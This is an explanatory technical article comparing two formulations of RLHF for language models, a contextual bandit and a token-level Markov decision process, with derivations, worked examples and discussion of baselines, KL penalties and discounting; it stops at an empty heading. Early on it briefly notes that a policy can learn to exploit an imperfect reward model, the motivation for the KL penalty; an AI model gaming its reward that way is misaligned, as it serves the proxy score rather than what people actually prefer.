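# Language model RLHF as a contextual bandit or as a token-level Markov decision process

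## The two ways of writing RLHF as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, or another learning system, to behave in ways people prefer. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a variant of reinforcement learning that relies on human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. Researchers used it on simulated robots and video games before it became known as part of ChatGPT's training.

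In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions, receives rewards, and shifts toward the actions that were rewarded. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model. A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, so there are two standard ways to define an action. Treating the whole response as one action with one reward makes the problem a contextual bandit, while treating each token as an action makes it a Markov decision process (MDP). Both describe the same model writing the same text for the same score, and researchers often switch between them without saying so.

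### The training loop

People cannot rate every response that a model writes during training, so RLHF first trains a reward model to stand in for them. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then trained the reward model on these rankings (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a single number. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other.

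Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop roughly as follows. The trainer draws a prompt x from a dataset, the policy samples a response y, and the reward model gives it a score r(x, y). The reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, also assigns a probability to the response. The trainer subtracts a penalty from the score based on the gap between this probability and the policy's. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights to make well-scored responses more likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

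The quantity that the policy learns to increase is, on average over prompts and responses:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. The logarithm can be positive or negative for a single response, but its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, which only approximates human judgment and which a policy can learn to exploit.

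One fact about language models lets this loop take either form. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL penalty on a response splits exactly into one piece for each token.

### Two definitions and how text fits them

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler who pulls one arm learns what that arm paid and nothing about the others. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before choosing. Formally, the problem consists of a distribution over contexts x, a set of actions, and a reward R(x, a) for taking action a in context x. In each round, the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives its reward, which ends the round. The next context does not depend on what the learner did.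 The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected reward.

An MDP extends the bandit to decisions made over a sequence of steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by five elements: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule p that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For text, the description also needs a distribution over starting states and a horizon H, the largest number of steps an episode can last. The learner tries to maximize the expected value of the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. "Markov" means that the present state and action must contain everything from the past that affects what comes next.

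A contextual bandit is an MDP whose episodes last one step. Cai (2025) states in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state.

The formal token-level version below follows *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) and adds the horizon and the usual discount factor. The prefix is the prompt plus the part of the response already written.

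| Element | Whole response as the action (contextual bandit) | Token as the action (MDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an episode | A prompt from the dataset | A prompt from the dataset |
| What the policy observes | The prompt | The prefix |
| Action | One complete response | The next token |
| Transition | None; the episode ends | Append the token to the prefix |
| Reward | Reward model's score minus the KL penalty on the response | A KL penalty at each token, plus the reward model's score at the last |
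| Discount factor | Plays no part | Usually 1 |
| Horizon | One step | The maximum response length |

Suppose a response has five tokens, the last of which marks the end of the text. The reward model gives it 2.0, β is 0.1, and the log ratios between policy and reference model at the five tokens are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.4, which sum to 1.0. In the bandit there is one reward, 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.9. In the MDP there are five, one per token: −0.05, −0.02, +0.01, 0 and 1.96. These also sum to 1.9, because splitting the reward across tokens doesn't change the total when there is no discounting.

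### How many actions there are

The two problems appear to differ greatly in size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token-level policy has 50,000 options at each step, while a policy that picks whole responses of 100 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, counted about 10⁹⁴ possible translations of 20 tokens at the same vocabulary size, of which their algorithm could test only one for each sentence. Current vocabularies can be larger. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

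One argument for the token-level MDP is that its action space grows more slowly with sequence length. According to *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024), the action space for a vocabulary V and length l grows as |V|ˡ when the learner chooses a whole sequence and as |V| × l when it chooses token by token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of 100 tokens, that would be about 10⁴⁷⁰ options for the whole sequence and 5 million for token-by-token choice.

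Having fewer actions helps any method that has to compare the options at a given choice, but the token-level version has a very large number of states instead. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) formally defines the state space to contain every token sequence up to the maximum length, and there are about as many of these as there are possible responses. A learner that had to visit each prefix separately would therefore be no better off than one that had to try each response.

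The network makes both problems manageable. It never lists the 10⁴⁷⁰ responses. It samples one by choosing 100 tokens in turn, and what it learns from one text carries over to similar texts. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a bandit policy maps a prompt to a distribution over sentences and so fails to capture the way language models generate text token by token. This is correct as a description of the decision problem, but the objection is weaker than it sounds, because anyone training a bandit policy computes that distribution as the product of token probabilities given above. The same paper calls this difference subtle and puts more weight on another, that an MDP allows a reward at every token.

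### An unusual Markov decision process

In most uses of reinforcement learning, transitions are a large part of the difficulty. When a robot pushes a cup, for example, the cup's path is not known in advance. When a language model writes on its own, the next state is the old prefix with the new token added to the end. This transition is deterministic and known exactly, so it does not have to be learned.

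The state also contains every past action. Two different token sequences never lead to the same prefix, because the prefix is the sequence, whereas in chess different orders of moves can lead to the same position. All possible states therefore form a tree with the prompt at its root and exactly one path to each node. The Markov condition holds by construction, since the state contains the full history. In practice, the state does not always contain the full text. Yang and colleagues describe systems that replace earlier turns with a summary or erase intermediate reasoning, and an ordinary model with a limited context window loses its oldest tokens when the text grows too long. Nguyen and colleagues, working with an earlier kind of network, used the network's internal vectors as the states instead of the text.

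After the prompt, all the randomness in generation comes from the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next token and samples one. The sampled tokens determine everything else. This normally includes the reward, since a frozen reward model in its usual form returns the same number for the same response. Live human raters would give varying scores. Nguyen and colleagues found that when crowd workers rated translations from 0 to 100, a translation with an average rating of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. Such disagreement affects how a reward model is fitted, but it doesn't make the reward random during policy training.

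In the token-level formulation, the number of steps in an episode is partly learned, because the token that ends the response is one of the policy's actions. If the policy doesn't choose that token, the episode ends at a maximum length. In a board game, by contrast, the rules determine when play stops.

The trainer draws each prompt independently of earlier answers, so a bad answer gets a low reward but does not affect later prompts. Within a response, a wrong early token stays in the prefix and the model has to continue from it, but the effects end with the last token. They last longer when a user replies or a search tool returns a page, because the prefix then includes text that the policy did not write. For single responses, *RL in Name Only?* concludes that the usual structural assumptions reduce the MDP to a contextual bandit, with the whole response as one "macro-action".

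### Sentences and reasoning steps as actions

An action can also be larger than one token and smaller than the entire response, because the product of probabilities can be cut anywhere and any cut gives a valid decision problem. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts training methods by whether the action is a token, a reasoning step or the full response. A reasoning step is a chunk of tokens that ends at a special delimiter, and all the tokens in it share one score.

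*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses actions of this intermediate size. Each action is the next reasoning step or the final answer, and it is appended to the state, as a token is in the token-level MDP. The model still generates each step token by token. *TDRM* (2025) starts with the token-level definition but then treats each newly generated sentence as an action, with a reward for each partial stretch of reasoning and another for the outcome.

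These actions are larger than a token and smaller than a full response. A 20-token sentence is one choice among Nguyen and colleagues' 10⁹⁴, and a 100-token response is five such choices in a row. These actions are attractive mainly because they are easier to judge than single tokens. A person or a trained checker can say whether a line of algebra is correct, but the question hardly makes sense for the token "the". This work comes from research on reasoning, where much of the training rewards checkable answers rather than human preferences. Mathematical solutions divide fairly naturally into steps, but it is less obvious how to divide a letter of condolence, which is closer to what RLHF was built for.

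Some researchers use actions that are not units of text. Yang and colleagues describe two systems, BWArea and CoLA, in which the policy picks from a small set of learned codes and a second model turns each code into tokens. So far these systems have worked only at moderate scale.

### From machine translation to InstructGPT

The whole-response view comes from machine translation. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) wanted a translation system that could learn from a user who rates its output without supplying a correct translation. They simulated the user with a score based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. The system proposed one translation and received a score for it, but never saw the reference.

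Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their algorithm receives an input, samples an output, obtains feedback on it and updates the weights, which are the basic steps of the RLHF loop. They took a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to new kinds of text using only simulated feedback. It gained 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. They also presented a version that learns from pairwise preferences, and they described the earlier work as reinforcement learning in a one-state MDP.

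Nguyen and colleagues combined the two formulations in the same year. They defined the task as a bandit, with a source sentence as context, a translation as the output and a rating as the reward, but solved it as a word-by-word MDP. A single rating measures how good a translation is but doesn't show where its mistakes are, so they trained a second network, a critic, to predict the final rating from each partial translation. They used "bandit" only to describe the feedback, which was one score per output. A lot of later confusion comes from thinking the word also restricts the choice of algorithm.

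Cai finds no marked algorithmic difference between these translation systems and RLHF for large language models. That is fair for the basic loop, but the 2017 objectives had no KL penalty and the human feedback was simulated.

In another line of work that led to RLHF, the MDP formulation came first. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In later applications to robots and games, people compared stretches of an agent's behavior in an environment, and the agent's actions clearly had consequences over time.

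The InstructGPT paper uses both the bandit and the token-level formulation, a few lines apart. "The environment is a bandit environment," Ouyang and colleagues write. It presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. But they train with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an algorithm designed for sequences of decisions. They subtract a KL penalty at each token and use a value function, which predicts the final reward and is initialized from the reward model's weights. Readers have classified the paper both ways. Ke and colleagues, for instance, list it as an example of training with tokens as actions.

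Rafailov and colleagues describe how RLHF with PPO mixes the two formulations. The reward model learns from comparisons between complete responses, as in a bandit. PPO then optimizes a per-token reward, which consists of a term from the reference model at every token plus the reward model's score at the last token. They call it an "interesting contradiction" that the reward is treated as in a bandit while the value function and the optimization operate per token. They contrast this with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses and was originally derived entirely as a bandit problem.

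A token-level MDP can use a score for the whole response without logical contradiction, because an MDP may have any reward function, including one that gives almost all of the reward at the final step. The difficulty is practical, because the critic has to predict, from a half-written response, a score that the reward model learned to give only to finished ones.

Later authors tend to assign the labels by algorithm. Lambert treats PPO with a learned critic as the standard example of the token-level MDP. He classes RLOO and GRPO as bandit methods; they compare several responses to the same prompt, compute one advantage for each response (how much better it scored than the others) and apply it to every token in that response. Ke and colleagues likewise class DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, as one-step reinforcement learning, though its best-known training rewarded checkable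 answers rather than human preferences. This division is not strict, because many GRPO implementations add a separate KL term for each token to their bandit-style advantage. The choice of label often doesn't affect training, since the two formulations give the same gradient when there is one reward at the end, no discounting and a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

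## When the two formulations give the same gradient

Training changes a model's weights only through the gradient, which gives the rate at which the average reward changes with each weight. If the bandit and the token-level MDP have the same gradient, the model learns the same thing under either formulation. The two gradients are equal for the simplest form of RLHF. The proof takes a few lines of calculus and also shows which changes to the method would make the gradients differ.

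### From a response to its tokens

In the bandit, the average reward for one prompt x is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y)

Changing the weights changes the probabilities, so the gradient is Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Nobody can add up 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. An identity for logarithms, ∇π = π · ∇log π, gets around this by turning the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

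∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

This is the REINFORCE gradient, where E means the average over responses sampled from the current policy. To estimate it, the trainer samples some responses, computes the change in weights that would make each response more likely, and multiplies that change by its reward.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Writing s_t for the prefix just before token t gives:

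∇J = E[ Σ_t R(x, y) · ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

The derivation began with whole responses and has arrived at a sum over tokens, in which every token has the same multiplier.

The token-level MDP starts from the other end. The standard policy gradient for an MDP multiplies each action's term by the rewards that arrive from that action onward. With γ equal to 1, these add up to G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T, and the gradient is:

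∇J = E[ Σ_t G_t · ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

If the reward is terminal, every per-token reward r before the last is zero, so the return G_t equals R(x, y) at every token. The two gradient formulas then agree for each sampled response, not only on average.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full token-level derivation. The probability of an episode includes the environment's transition probabilities as well as the policy's token probabilities, but the transition probabilities do not depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero. It would also be zero if transitions were random, so the agreement between the two formulations does not depend on text having deterministic transitions.

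A short code sample from Lambert illustrates the equality. It adds up the token log-probabilities of each response, multiplies the sum by a single advantage and averages over the batch. The code is the same whether we treat each response as one action or each token as an action.

### Baselines that depend on the prefix

Trainers rarely multiply by the raw reward. They subtract a baseline first, and the token-level view permits a different baseline b(s_t) at every prefix. This looks like extra information that could steer the policy somewhere else, but it leaves the average gradient unchanged. For any fixed prefix, with v running over the vocabulary:

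E[ b(s_t) · ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ] = b(s_t) · Σ_v π(v | s_t) · ∇log π(v | s_t)

= b(s_t) · Σ_v ∇π(v | s_t) = b(s_t) · ∇1 = 0

The last step works because the next-token probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights. The proof requires only that b(s_t) does not depend on y_t, the token chosen next. Even if b(s_t) predicts the reward poorly, the average gradient stays the same.

The same two lines also apply when each token receives its own reward. Let R be the sum of these rewards. The whole-response formula multiplies the gradient of token t's log-probability by R, while the token-level formula multiplies it by G_t, which excludes rewards received before token t. The prefix determines those earlier rewards, so they act as a baseline and contribute zero on average. The reward therefore doesn't have to come only at the end. If the token rewards sum to R and γ is 1, the two gradients have the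 same average, though they may differ on a single response.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) extends this to unobserved token rewards. Its main theorem shows that if the response's reward is a discounted sum of these token rewards, response-level rewards alone still give an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. The general result requires sampling extra continuations at each step, which would take a lot of compute for long responses. The paper concludes that methods such as GRPO and RLOO are capable of "token-level modeling". This is right about the average gradient, but an unbiased estimate can still be very noisy.

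A critic offers a second way to reduce noise, which people often confuse with a baseline. Let V(s) be the exact average reward from prefix s onward. Instead of multiplying token t by the reward that the response happened to earn, the trainer can use V of the prefix that includes token t. This averages over everything the policy might have written afterward. It keeps the mean gradient the same, provided that V is exact. With a terminal reward, the advantage of a token is then the change in V that it causes:

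A_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

For the last token, R replaces V(s_{t+1}). The intermediate values cancel, so the token advantages add up to R − V(x), which is the whole-response advantage with the average reward as baseline.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has exactly two tokens, each of which is A or B. The policy gives A and B a probability of one half each at both positions, and only AA earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 once the first token is A, and 0 once it is B.

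The network produces a raw number, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. When A has a probability of one half as the first token, the derivative of the sampled first token's log-probability with respect to A's logit is +0.5 if that token was A and −0.5 if it was B. Multiplying this derivative by the first token's advantage gives the gradient estimate from each response.

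| Response | Reward | Whole-response advantage, tokens 1 and 2 | Exact-value advantage, tokens 1 and 2 | Estimate for first-token logit of A, whole response | Same, exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| AB | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| BA | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| BB | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

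The four responses are equally likely, and both estimates average 0.125. Direct calculation gives the same answer, because the average reward is half the probability that the first token is A, and the derivative of that probability with respect to the logit is 0.25. The variance is 0.03125 for the whole-response estimate and 0 for the estimate that uses exact values.

The row for AB shows where the noise comes from. A was the correct first token, but the second token made the response fail, and the whole-response method lowers the probability of both. Enough samples of AA offset this error for the first token. With exact values, the first token gets credit for raising the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, whatever the second token is.

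At the first token, both methods subtract the same baseline, 0.25, because the prefix is only the prompt. The exact-value method removes the noise there by replacing the observed reward with V. A prefix baseline alone starts to help at the second token. If the first token is B, the response cannot succeed, but the whole-response method still assigns −0.25 to the second token and pushes the policy away from whichever letter it sampled. These pushes cancel on average, but subtracting V(B) = 0 instead of 0.25 removes them.

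The choice of view alone changes nothing here, but the baseline and the value estimate change the noise. Someone who writes the problem as a token-level MDP and uses only a prompt baseline gets the 0.75 and −0.25 of the whole-response column. The prefix terms average to zero, so someone who writes it as a bandit can add them to reduce noise. In this example, we can find V by counting four responses, but a real critic has to learn it and will make errors.

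*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating the whole response as one action is more appropriate for RLHF with human preferences, because the reward model scores only finished text. The paper distinguishes REINFORCE on the full return from what it calls vanilla policy gradient, which counts rewards from each token onward and subtracts a learned prefix baseline. With an undiscounted return, the two have the same average gradient, by the proof above. They therefore optimize the same objective, and if one trains better, the cause is noise or the difficulty of learning the baseline.

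### Baselines from other responses

RLOO and GRPO take their baselines from the rewards R₁, …, R_G of G responses to the same prompt. RLOO's baseline for a response is the average reward of the others:

A_i = R_i − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If one of four responses gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, RLOO gives that response an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58.

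RLOO's baseline excludes the response's own reward, so it is independent of the response's tokens and the proof applies. The group mean includes that reward, which seems to violate this independence condition, but Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the effect is trivial. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, gives RLOO's gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G, and adjusting the learning rate compensates for this constant factor. In the example, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of RLOO's.

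GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the multiplier varies from prompt to prompt. The division doubles the advantages when half the responses to a prompt are correct, and multiplies them by about 4.1 when one in sixteen is correct. Lambert points out that this favors prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. The division therefore changes the average gradient over the dataset as well as reducing noise, but the change is the same in the bandit and the MDP.

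Han and Hu interpret the policy gradient as the covariance between the reward and the score, ∇log π(y | x). The two are equal because the score averages to zero under the current policy. The covariance measures how much the reward tends to rise with the score's component along a given direction in weight space. RLOO estimates it with the ordinary sample covariance.

Their variance formulas also show how much variance is added by estimating the baseline from a few responses. In the two-token example with G = 4, the averaged estimate for the first-token logit has a variance of 0.0078 if the trainer knows the true mean reward, and 0.0130 if RLOO estimates it from the other three responses. With G = 32, estimating the mean adds only about 6% to the variance.

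The mean reward isn't always the best constant to subtract, either. The baseline with the lowest variance is an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to the squared length of its score:

b* = E[ R · ‖∇log π(y | x)‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π(y | x)‖² ]

In the two-token example, all four scores have the same norm, so b* is 0.25. In real training, longer responses tend to have scores with larger norms. Han and Hu expect the best baseline to be above the mean reward because longer responses also tend to get higher rewards. On a task where wrong answers tend to be longer, the same formula would give a baseline below the mean reward.

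Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, tested how much the noise matters. Their baseline varies by token position and gives more weight to responses whose tokens so far have produced large gradients. Measuring those gradients would require a separate backward pass for every token, so they use a stand-in computed from the model's output probabilities. The stand-in is close to zero for tokens that the model was nearly certain to choose. The ideal baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but estimating it from a finite group introduces a small bias.

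In single-turn experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, the comparison methods improved for hundreds of steps before their gradients surged and their scores collapsed, while training with the new baseline stayed stable. With groups of four responses, the new baseline matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut token use by more than 65% across reasoning tasks with and without tools. The rewards in these tasks came from checkable answers rather than human preferences. The method gives each token its own advantage without a critic or any reward before the end, so neither the contextual bandit nor the token-level MDP label fits it well.

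### The KL penalty inside the reward

The derivation so far treats R as a fixed number, but in RLHF R includes the KL penalty, β · Σ_t ρ_t, which depends on the policy. Here ρ_t = log [ π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] is the log ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to token t.

A change in the weights affects the average penalty by changing both the log ratio of each response and how likely the policy is to produce it. The first effect contributes E[∇log π(y | x)], which is zero, and the REINFORCE formula already accounts for the second. A trainer can therefore compute the penalty when sampling the response, subtract it from the reward and treat the result as a constant when differentiating, as Shen and colleagues describe for standard PPO training.

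In the five-token response from the previous section, the token rewards were −0.05, −0.02, +0.01, 0 and 1.96. A whole-response method multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of these rewards, 1.9. A token-level method multiplies it by the sum of the rewards from that token on, which gives 1.9, 1.95, 1.97, 1.96 and 1.96. The two methods differ by 0.05 at the second token because the token-level method drops the first token's penalty, which later tokens cannot change. Rewards from earlier tokens depend only on the prefix, so dropping them is equivalent to subtracting a baseline and does not change the average gradient.

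Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that dropping the past terms removes almost half the terms in the KL part of the estimate. They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the KL divergence between them as the only objective. The divergence fell faster than with the plain whole-response estimate when they dropped the past terms, and also when they kept those terms and subtracted a leave-one-out baseline. They found the two methods hard to combine because a useful baseline for the remaining KL at each token is difficult to compute.

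### The KL penalty inside the loss

GRPO usually leaves the reward unchanged and adds a separate KL term to the loss. This term has the same regularizing role as a KL penalty in the reward, but its gradient is different, although Shen and colleagues say that "only the point of insertion differs".

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) compares putting the KL penalty in the reward with putting it in the loss. When the penalty is in the reward, the KL part of the gradient weights token t by the sum of the log ratios from t to the end. The weight is only the log ratio at t, ρ_t, when an exact per-token KL is in the loss. The loss version therefore ignores how a token affects the policy's later divergence from the reference.

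Suppose the policy and the reference model both choose the first token, A or B, with equal probability. After B, they continue to agree. After A, the policy gives one continuation a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.5, a KL divergence of about 0.37. With KL in the reward, the penalty discourages starting with A because the policy diverges from the reference after A. With KL in the loss, the penalty affects only the second token's distribution, moving it back toward the reference.

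The loss version of the KL penalty treats each token as a separate one-step problem. Researchers call it "token-level KL", which is misleading because a token-level MDP would count each token's later consequences and would give the same average gradient as the bandit.

Adding KL to the loss can also produce the wrong gradient. A trainer has only sampled tokens from which to estimate the KL, and may let software differentiate that estimate. Tang and Munos show that if the estimate is the plain log ratio, the resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference policy. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the log ratios, which averages to zero, and misses the change in how likely the policy is to sample each token.

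GRPO estimates the KL divergence from policy to reference as w − 1 − log w, where w is the token's reference probability divided by its policy probability. This estimate has the same average as the plain log ratio and varies less. Differentiating it pulls the policy toward the reference, but gives the gradient of the KL divergence from reference to policy at each prefix instead. Tang and Munos consider this a bug that happens to have a useful effect.

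This matters more the further the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems with a small drift from the reference, GRPO's estimate and a correct one produced similar curves of reward against KL. In the imitation experiment, where the two models began far apart, training with GRPO's estimate made little progress, and the correct whole-response gradient beat the best per-token loss.

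In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the placements of the KL term by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with reinforcement learning. Only one of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient for the whole-response KL.

| KL estimate | Placement | Unbiased gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Yes | Stable |
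| Log ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| GRPO's estimate | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| GRPO's estimate | Loss | No | Stable |

The unbiased combination also produced models that did better on math and on science questions outside the training material. Training was stable with GRPO's usual choice despite its bias, which helps explain why so many people use it without trouble.

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite placement, with KL in the loss, for reasoning and agentic training. They accept that KL in the reward looks more correct for the stated objective, but argue that it doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable, because it penalizes each token for every later divergence. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a math benchmark with their method and 50.8% with GRPO. This is weak evidence about placement, because GRPO also puts KL in the loss, and their method changed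 the reference model and the KL estimate.

The two recommendations may both be right in their own settings. Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, while Zhang and Ba's argument concerns much longer ones. Both groups trained on tasks with checkable answers, and Lambert reports that many teams now omit the KL penalty for such tasks. The reward model in RLHF is easier to exploit than an answer check, so there is more reason to want the penalty that the objective actually specifies.

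### Conditions for the equality

The bandit and the token-level MDP give the same average gradient under these conditions:

- The responses come from the current policy.
- γ is 1, so a token's distance from the end does not shrink its share of the reward.
- The token rewards add up to the response's reward.
- No baseline depends on the token it judges, and any value that replaces the observed reward is exact. A learned critic meets this only approximately.
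- The KL penalty is in the reward, or there is none.
- The loss adds up the token terms without dividing by the length of the response. GRPO's usual loss does divide, a step that Lambert attributes to common practice and not to the derivation.

Current systems routinely break the sampling condition. They take several training steps on one batch, and they often use different software to generate text and to compute gradients, so the probabilities differ slightly even when the weights are the same. The usual correction multiplies by an importance ratio. A single ratio for the whole response recovers the true gradient, while separate ratios for each token give the gradient of an approximation. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that this approximation matches the true objective only to first order around the policy that generated the samples.

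Trainers also cap large ratios, and Han and Hu find that the two formulations differ more when they do. With capped ratios, the weighted score no longer averages zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change the gradient. If the cap applies to the ratio for a whole response, subtracting the group mean fixes this completely. If it applies token by token, subtracting the group mean is not enough, because the nonzero averages add up to a different total along each response and can correlate with the reward. Score centering fixes this by subtracting the average weighted score at each prefix. This average is a sum over the vocabulary, which is feasible to compute. Centering the score of a whole response would require a sum over every possible text, but it isn't needed because subtracting the group mean is enough in that case.

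## What discounting does to a response

The bandit and the token-level MDP give the same average gradient only if the discount factor γ is 1, because a smaller γ shrinks the reward further with each token of delay.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end, such as keeping a power grid balanced. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20. Discounting also rewards a robot more for reaching a door sooner, and it reduces noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, which depend on many later choices. Text generation doesn't need discounting to keep the total finite, since every response has a maximum length. Yang and colleagues call γ = 1 mathematically sound for this reason. A contextual bandit has no use for γ, because its only reward immediately follows its only action.

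### How much of the reward reaches each token

With a terminal reward R, the return at a token k steps before the last one is γᵏ · R. This factor falls quickly:

| Steps from the end | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the first words of a 100-token answer receive less than 1% of the reward that the last word receives, so the model learns very little about how to choose them. Yet the first words often determine whether the model answers or refuses, and which approach it takes.

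This loss of signal comes from how trainers usually implement discounting. In a response of T tokens, the discounted value of the reward, measured from the start, is γᵀ⁻¹ · R. The exact gradient of the discounted objective, given by the REINFORCE formula, uses this value as the multiplier for every token, so a bandit can reproduce it by using γᵀ⁻¹ · R as the reward for the whole response. PPO implementations normally multiply token t by γᵀ⁻ᵗ · R instead, which omits a factor of γᵗ⁻¹ and gives early tokens less weight than late ones.

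### Short good answers and long bad ones

Both versions push the policy toward short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. At γ = 0.95, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.38 at the start of a 20-token response and 0.14 at the start of a 40-token one. A final reward of −1 is worth −0.38 and −0.14, so a longer response reduces the penalty. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) derive a similar pattern for λ, a setting in PPO's advantage estimate that does not discount the objective.

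Discounting is awkward for RLHF because it can make the ranking of responses depend on where the reward model's zero point lies. That point is arbitrary, since training determines only the differences between scores. Suppose a 40-token response scores 2 and a 20-token response scores 1. With γ at 0.95, their discounted values are 0.27 and 0.38, so the shorter response ranks higher despite its lower score. Subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged, but the discounted values become −0.14 and −0.75, so the longer response ranks higher. With γ at 1, the longer response is ahead by 1 in both cases.

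Discounting also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) defines the return so that γ shrinks later KL penalties as well as later rewards. Early in a response, this shrinks the reward more than the total penalty, because the reward comes only at the end while penalties come at every token. Take a 100-token response with a score of 2, β at 0.1 and a log ratio of 0.1 at every token. Without discounting, the return at the first token contains a reward of 2 and penalties of 1. At γ = 0.95, it contains a reward of about 0.012 and penalties of about 0.20, or about 16 times the reward. At the last token, discounting changes neither the reward nor the penalty.

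### The IMDB experiment

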